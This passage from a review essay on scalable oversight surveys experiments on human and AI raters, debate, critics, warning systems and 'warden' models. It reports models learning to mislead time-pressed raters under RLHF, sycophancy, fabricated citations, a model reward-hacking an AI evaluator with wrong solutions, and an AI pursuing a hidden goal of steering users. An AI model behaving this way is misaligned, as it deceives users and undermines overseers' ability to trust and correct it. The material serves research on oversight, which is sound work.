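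The 35 evaluators in the reading task were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten in the programming task were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Both groups were competent at the general skill their task required, but they had little time. Readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

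Time pressure alone can't explain the change, since the limits were the same before and after RLHF. Neither can reduced effort, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later model's code (558 seconds against 540). But the time limits probably explain much of why the evaluators were so easy to mislead. Without a time limit, groups of three to five people had already worked out the right answers to the reading questions, so the task needed more time rather than rare knowledge. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' ability, as they acknowledge, so their experiment can't show how much expertise would have helped.

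Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it had no information about which answer was right. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, and nearly nine in ten questions could not be answered from that. The model could therefore increase its reward only by sounding more convincing.

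When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, and used a newer base model and revised prompts, accuracy rose to about 70% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They reran only the set-up based on Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The rater in the original design had read none of the passage, which is an extreme case, like someone who knows nothing about a subject and judges answers entirely by how they sound. The design could be defended because a hurried human rater can't read the whole passage either. Still, the original experiment is reasonable evidence about such extreme cases but weak evidence about ordinary training.

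Invented citations may be a more current example, since a fake reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training and found that fabrication rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. A simple reward model that was given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since models may also invent sources because they have learned to do as the user asks. Raters need diligence more than expertise here, as anyone with a search engine could catch many of the fakes.

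### Do raters prefer answers that agree?

Ratings could also teach sycophancy if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the early evidence for this. The study used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then estimated how each feature had affected the choices of crowd-workers who compared the pairs for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

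Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave a persuasive response that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistake, and people may well do worse when rating replies to their own.

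Another test suggests how much sycophancy better raters could prevent. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 responses to each misconception from a model told to be sycophantic, then had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a simulated rater that always preferred truthful responses. Perfect judgment therefore removed about two thirds of the sycophancy. In the remaining cases, presumably none of the responses was truthful. Real experts would do worse than this simulated rater, but how much worse is unclear.

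A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker preference for agreement, which depends on who is rating and what they are asked to do. The study used a language model to grade responses in three collections of human ratings, including the Anthropic data. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

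| Collection | Raters | All claims | False claims on moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Some of this preference is harmless, because it is often strongest when the user is right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves. This figure would fit the earlier evidence that people seldom question an AI that shares their mistake. But the three groups also saw different prompts and followed different instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who the raters were.

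None of these comparisons separates experts from lay people. The obvious way to do so is to have both groups rate the same correct and sycophantic answers, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Experts would probably do better only on claims they knew to be false.

Raters may also deserve less of the blame for sycophancy than they usually get. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, models trained on example answers scored at least 92% as high before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But undetected errors may still matter at the earlier stage. People or other models write the example answers, and a developer who can't see what is wrong with an example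 may well include it.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

User ratings seem to have contributed to sycophancy in one of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

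OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial individually.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicions. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision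 it later called wrong.

These testers were experienced model designers, with expertise in how a model ought to behave rather than in medicine or law. That expertise let them sense a problem that ordinary users apparently missed or enjoyed, but nobody with the power to stop the release acted on their doubts. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch even when other results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change training to steer models away from sycophancy. This is the company's own account of one incident, and it doesn't report how many testers had doubts or how often similar doubts about other models proved unfounded.

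### Grading by people who do the job

Favourable test scores can also hide differences that skilled graders see. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

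An earlier round found no such gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a grade of 65% for each of the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. That round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the later round was about the same size, two tasks could account for the whole 17-point gap. The grades also reflect one organisation's idea of good work.

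Still, a developer would find a reason to prefer one model in the staff's grades but not in the benchmark index. The study compares expert grading with benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether lay graders would have seen the gap too. They might have noticed an ugly chart, but would probably have been worse at judging whether a research plan addressed the right question.

AI raters can replace slow, expensive expert grading, but they too can reward errors they fail to detect. The models in Epoch's study tended to prefer their own output to better human work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve reasoning problems using an AI evaluator's judgments of its answers. Accuracy improved at first but later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would accept.

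Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. If that holds more widely, experts might not need to rate every answer, and could do more good by carefully working out the correct answers to a small number of prompts. This would work only for questions that the experts can settle themselves.

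## Can people oversee a model that knows more than they do?

People can catch some errors made by a model that knows more than they do, but in experiments so far they have seldom ended up much more accurate than the model itself. In most of the studies described above, someone with enough knowledge and time could have spotted the error. Scalable oversight is for cases where the available overseers can't. To study those cases, researchers need questions that are too hard for the overseers but not for the people who mark the results.

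### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this question, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

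*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

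| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both their own unaided score and the model's best score by about ten points or more. Some tested the model by asking for individual facts before asking the whole question, presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question, or restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. They also found that the model could be too deferential and go along with their misunderstandings.

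The table covers only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well alone, with scores of 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions. This was reasonable, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But both excluded people did better without the model than the others did with it, so on these questions skill at the task helped more than the assistant did.

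Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not. Even so, access to the model raised their average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, a little more than it raised their accuracy. When the four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong about one time in five.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

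Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offer a less hopeful explanation of these results. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers, and the model has the same accuracy *a* whether or not the person knows the answer, together they score

k + (1 − k)a

An overseer who knows a fraction k of the answers can add k(1 − a) to the score of a model that is right a fraction a of the time, without having to find a flaw in anything the model wrote. This benefit shrinks as the model improves. Someone who knows 30% of the answers adds 12 percentage points to a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 1.5 points to one that is right 95% of the time.

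The formula closely fits Bowman's exam results. If participants guessed among the four options whenever they didn't know an answer, they would have to know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly to score 57.2% alone. Had they accepted the model's direct answers instead of guessing, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4% with the model's help. The match must be partly luck, because there were only four participants and the two conditions used different questions.

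For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72.0%, but participants scored 76.8%. They could search the story for passages the model quoted, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from checking.

Recchia and colleagues based their explanation on the transcripts. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The difference was larger in a replication (3.6 against 5.8). This pattern may suggest that cross-examining the model wasn't the main source of accuracy, but it doesn't show that cross-examination was useless, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The story questions showed no such pattern.

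The formula also holds only if people are always right when they think they know the answer. If they are right only a fraction *c* of those times, the gain becomes k(c − a), which is a loss when the model is more accurate than their confident answers. The table compares a novice who feels sure of 30% of answers with an expert who feels sure of 70%.

| Model alone | Novice, always right when sure | Expert, always right when sure | Novice, right 90% of the time when sure | Expert, right 90% of the time when sure |
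|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 88% | 69% | 81% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |

The expert adds much more than the novice with the weakest model, but with the strongest, an expert who is right 90% of the time when sure does more harm than the novice, because the expert relies on the model less often. Real experts are probably right more often than novices when they feel sure, which would delay this reversal. But if a model became more accurate than even experts' confident answers, experts would get the best results by always deferring to it, and would then catch none of its errors.

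### Non-experts who did worse than the model

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. When the researchers had asked the model the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

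Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. On their own, they were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the model they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. If they had known a tenth of the answers and copied the model's on the rest, they would have scored 77.5%.

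When the model's direct answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants finished with the right one, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also finished with the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions the model got right. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6, similar to that of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

Of the 72 apparent catches, 20 were not real, because the model gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. People can therefore catch some errors without knowing the subject, as long as the model is inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at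 deception.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. They did do better than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense, because an expert who reads a case for one answer can often think of the case for the other, while a non-expert may need to be shown it.

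### Research that confirmed wrong answers

One objection is that these participants couldn't look anything up and spent only about seven minutes on each question. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

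The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Subject experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research than before, including when it was wrong. This was true even of those who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer about contract law might define every term correctly and then apply a rule to a case it doesn't cover. A non-expert who looks up the definitions will find them all correct and may trust the conclusion more, whereas a lawyer would be more likely to check whether the rule applies.

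Another ten people answered the questions without AI help and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than the main group's. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the model's own 75%. If so, seeing the answer first could lower scores most among the most capable overseers, but this is only a hint because the group had just ten people, who weren't randomly assigned.

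Professional experience in medicine or law didn't significantly predict how well participants did. This is weak evidence about domain expertise, because few participants had such experience. The analysis also combined all four subjects, so a lawyer's advantage on the legal questions would have been hard to detect if it didn't extend to Lojban.

### One adviser or two

Showing people a case for each answer is the simplest form of an oversight method called debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either system decides which answer is right. For this to work, true arguments must be more persuasive overall than false ones, perhaps because an opponent can point out a flaw the judge would have missed.

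Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also describes double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser sees the other's claims. The difference in results between debate and double consultancy shows how much the judge gains from hearing the two sides refute each other.

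*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had human judges answer questions about stories they couldn't see in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from one human adviser. Advisers who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. The best two judges decided 36 human debates between them and got every one right.

When AI did the arguing instead of people, the judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. This was partly because the AI was much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. A single adviser is fairly safe if it can't make a falsehood sound plausible, but models have improved a lot since 2023.

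A more persuasive adviser can make a judge less accurate. Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and convinces the judge 90% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong. The judge is then right in 90% of the first cases and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. If a more persuasive adviser raises those rates to 95% and 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to 62.5%. If the adviser always convinces the judge, it falls to 50%.

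*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that more persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. More capable judges also did better in debates but hardly any better in consultancy. If the same is true of people, an overseer's ability helps more when they have an opposing argument to weigh.

These experiments mostly created the gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. A debater can close much of that gap by quoting the decisive sentence, which anyone can understand. Debate has helped less when judges can read the whole text, so some of its benefit seems to come from finding evidence rather than improving the judge's reasoning. In surgery or contract law, a non-expert could read the decisive sentence and still not see why it mattered.

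*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. Some accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. The judges were more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. An adviser that agreed with a judge's first opinion often strengthened it, whether or not it was right, much as a sycophantic chatbot would. Judges often resisted an adviser that disagreed with them. Debate most helped judges with mainstream views, so it may do less for people with more false beliefs to correct.

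Consultancy is also an unusually weak baseline, because the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. In practice, a model normally argues for the answer it has chosen, which is called open consultancy. A judge who always agrees with such a model is as accurate as the model, and that accuracy was hard to beat in both of Recchia's experiments. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern model.

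### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a newer study, used open consultancy as its baseline, but all of its judges were models. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Their scoring gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and they didn't reject many more of the right ones. The critic therefore made those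 judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just more likely to reject any solution.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings with no benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and once a critic joined, the judge checked the solution much less often and summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit.

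Model judges may be a poor guide to how people would behave. As its title indicates, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference between the two. Elasky and colleagues also cite separate studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), which found that AI-written critiques helped human reviewers find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code.

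A critic can make up for an overseer's failure to think of the right test. In Kaufman and Murali's list example, most of the programmers who missed the error could probably have confirmed it in seconds if a critic had pointed to the repeated number.

But AI critics also invent flaws, and a reviewer has to recognise these. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic objects to 14 of the faulty ones and 16 of the sound ones. A reviewer who accepts every objection catches 70% of the faulty programs but also rejects 20% of the sound ones. An expert who dismisses half of the invented flaws and none of the real ones still catches 70% of the faulty programs but rejects only 10% of the sound ones. Expertise is still useful, but more for judging the critic's objections than for finding faults.

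It is uncertain whether critics will keep up with the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise. Critics can also draw people's attention to minor faults, as AI-written reviews did for the expert developers mentioned earlier.

### Can AI judges replace experts?

If AI could judge specialist work as well as experts do, the shortage of experts would matter less. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this on research methods. They took descriptions of experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and used a language model to add one serious flaw to each, such as letting a method learn from data that should have been kept for testing it. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Other models then had to pick the sounder of the two versions.

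Each model judged all 1,858 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit for a pair only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored about 78%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so its verdict often depended on which version came first.

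The models often identified the relevant problem and then dismissed it. They took extra detail, openness or common practice as signs of rigour. One preferred a flawed design partly because it disclosed the flaw. Models did better when they were told that one of the two designs was flawed, much as the freelance developers wrote safer code after a reminder about security.

In ordinary oversight, a reviewer has one proposal and no sound version to compare it with. When models scored each version separately, Opus 5 again did best, but it scored the sound version higher only 68.8% of the time (chance is 50%).

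This doesn't show that human experts would do better, because Ebadian and colleagues didn't measure unaided human performance. They asked people with graduate training in the field to review 210 pairs, with the differences highlighted, and then say whether the intended flaw was real. The reviewers doubted or rejected 44 of the flaws. In most of those cases, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but considered the change a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. The sample deliberately included many pairs that the best models had got wrong, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole set is valid. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable judgments.

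### Questions that divide the experts

Experts disagree more about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. When two researchers independently compared the same proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, little better than chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Agreement with researchers outside the pair reached 68%, but only for judgments the person felt strongly confident about. Across all judgments, discussion didn't improve agreement.

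To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told not to. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time.

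The gap between 60% and 77% suggests that models were not ready to replace these researchers in August 2026. But the 77% applies to the clearest cases, and it measures agreement rather than correctness. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which taught us more, so a model could in principle have better judgment than the researchers and still score badly.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement.

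| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely | 23% |
| Different views on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
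| Other | 19% |

Closer reading and wider knowledge of the field could resolve the misreadings and the cases of unknown earlier work, which make up about a quarter of the total. The two largest categories are harder to resolve, because two people who know everything published on a technique can still expect different results from it, and neither can show that the other is wrong until someone tries it. In such cases an overseer may be tempted to accept whatever the AI proposes, as most of the analysts who worked with Claude Code did.

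*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. It argues that developers who hand safety research to AI agents could end up with convincing but badly mistaken assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Training on human approval can leave errors that people don't notice, and AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because a person wouldn't make them. For example, an agent might give a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

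This is an argument about future systems rather than an experimental result. Human researchers also make errors that go undetected. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct an error, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

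They also point out that experts could check every study correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose five safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, and fail only when it is false, the chance is still 20%. A reviewer who checks each test separately could find no mistakes in any of them.

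## What strengthens or weakens an overseer's ability to catch errors?

Warnings about particular outputs have so far helped people more than payment or training. In two recent experiments, people made better decisions when a second source told them which AI advice to doubt. Paying people to be accurate made them a little more careful, and teaching them about sycophancy changed what the AI wrote without improving their own answers. None of these experiments compared experts with novices, so they don't show which group benefits more. Months of regular AI use may also weaken the skill that checking depends on, although the evidence is mixed.

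### A traffic light beside each recommendation

A rating beside each output can help an overseer with little time choose which ones to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested such a rating on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic-light color. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

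Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues.

The 7.6-point gain combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the physicians became better at telling the two apart. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so physicians could have improved just by trusting all of them less. The traffic light probably did more than lower their trust across the board, since it gave different signals for different cases. But the trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

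The light's reliability depends on the models behind it. Three ratings add little to one if the models overlook the same errors, just as safety tests add little to one another if they share an assumption. If each model overlooks 20% of ChatGPT's errors, the light would stay green for 20% of the wrong recommendations when all three overlook the same errors, but for less than 1% when their oversights are unrelated.

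A green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light. Imagine a physician who catches 50% of errors without a light, 80% when the light gives a warning, and 30% when it is green. If the light gives a warning for a share *s* of the errors, the physician's catch rate is

0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)

This comes to about 80% if the oversights are unrelated and 70% if they are identical. The light does harm if it warns of fewer than 40% of errors. These numbers are invented, but radiologists and breast-screening readers have similarly missed more cancers when software failed to mark them.

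The trial may have been an easy test for the light, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and there was no particular reason to expect three other models to share them. An error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap or misconception that other models have too, as when all five AI reviews marked a faulty interest-rate calculation as correct. Using models from different families should reduce this problem, but they learn from much of the same text.

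Having a separate model rate the chatbot's recommendations might be more useful against sycophantic errors, though nobody appears to have tested this. A model that is given the case and the recommendation, but not the physician's opinion, can't tailor its rating to that opinion. A light based on its rating could therefore turn red even when the physician and the chatbot agree on a wrong diagnosis, which is when people are least likely to check.

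### A second AI that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about an AI's behaviour rather than its accuracy. They recruited 120 people online to make four decisions in conversation with an AI: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four decisions, such as persuading the person to hire the weaker candidate, and only tried to help in the other two.

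Half of the experiment's conditions included a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings but couldn't block or change what the first AI wrote. The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 points in the hiring scenario, where it wasn't statistically significant.

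The warden also made people reject some good advice. Helpful AIs succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when the warden was present. In the hiring scenario, it too often treated an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. Some of the lost successes did no harm, since people who refused to give the coding assistant access to a whole folder sometimes offered to upload the specific files it needed.

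Judging by these figures, people seem to have become better at telling helpful AIs from those with hidden goals, as well as more suspicious. If resisting a hidden goal counts as a catch, the catch rate rose from 34.6% to 69.6%, which adds 0.91 to d′. The rise in false alarms would cancel this gain only if people had initially rejected fewer than about 2% of the helpful AIs' suggestions. If they had initially rejected 10%, for example, the false alarm rate would have risen to 18.6% and d′ from about 0.9 to 1.4.

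People achieved that improvement with the warden's help, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have recognised manipulation any better once the warden was gone. The participants were members of the public, and a hiring manager or professional investor might have needed the warnings less, or found more reason to dismiss them.

The warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was weaker than the model it watched (Gemini 3 Flash), which is encouraging for scalable oversight. In simulations where language models played the users, the AI with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the AI itself. Perhaps a model can recognise pressure or one-sided argument without knowing the right answer. However, wardens hindered helpful AIs more in the simulations, reducing their success rate by 14.8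 percentage points.

Wachowiak and colleagues told some simulated users to be cautious and watch for manipulation, without giving them a warden. This worked about as well as some wardens, but several other wardens worked better.

Sycophancy may be harder for a warden to recognise than a hidden goal, because a manipulator has to move the person towards an option they might not otherwise choose, while a sycophantic AI supports the option they already favour. A warden may also be sycophantic itself. In the experiment's investment scenario, some people already wanted to avoid the worst outcome, although their stated aim was to maximise returns. The warden reinforced that preference and presented a helpful AI's focus on expected returns as possible manipulation.

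### Paying people to be right

People who notice that they don't know enough to judge an answer can still avoid an error by saying "I don't know". In an organisation, this might send the question to a specialist. But Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people almost stopped saying this when they had access to an AI.

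Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Each person received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%.

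The later experiments added financial incentives. In the third, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder before each question. The table shows how the average person's answers changed.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
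| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Access to the AI lowered the share of unanswered questions by 30 percentage points, and payment raised it back by only six. In the second experiment, where people read about the payment only once, it did not significantly change how often they declined to answer. In the third, paid participants with access to the AI would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without it.

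People with access to the AI got fewer questions right than those without it, so some must have accepted a wrong suggestion where they could have remembered or guessed the right answer. In the second experiment, people with the AI and no payment rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

Payment made people rely on the AI less. In the third experiment, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions with payment, compared with 5.3 without it. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, but payment still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. Holding people accountable had a similar effect in one of the experiments by Skitka and colleagues, though not among professional pilots.

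Payment may have made people more suspicious without making them better at recognising errors. The experiments can't show whether they improved, because almost all of the advice was wrong.

The experiments also don't show how experts would respond to payment. Money can encourage people to use what they already know, and experts know more. But doctors and lawyers, like the pilots, already have strong reasons to be right, so a few cents might add little motivation.

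### Training users to resist sycophancy

Users can also try to get better answers in the first place by asking questions that don't invite agreement. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training helps people do this. They recruited 60 people with little experience of chatbots and gave them survival problems that involved ranking items by importance. For each problem, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The researchers compared the results with expert rankings.

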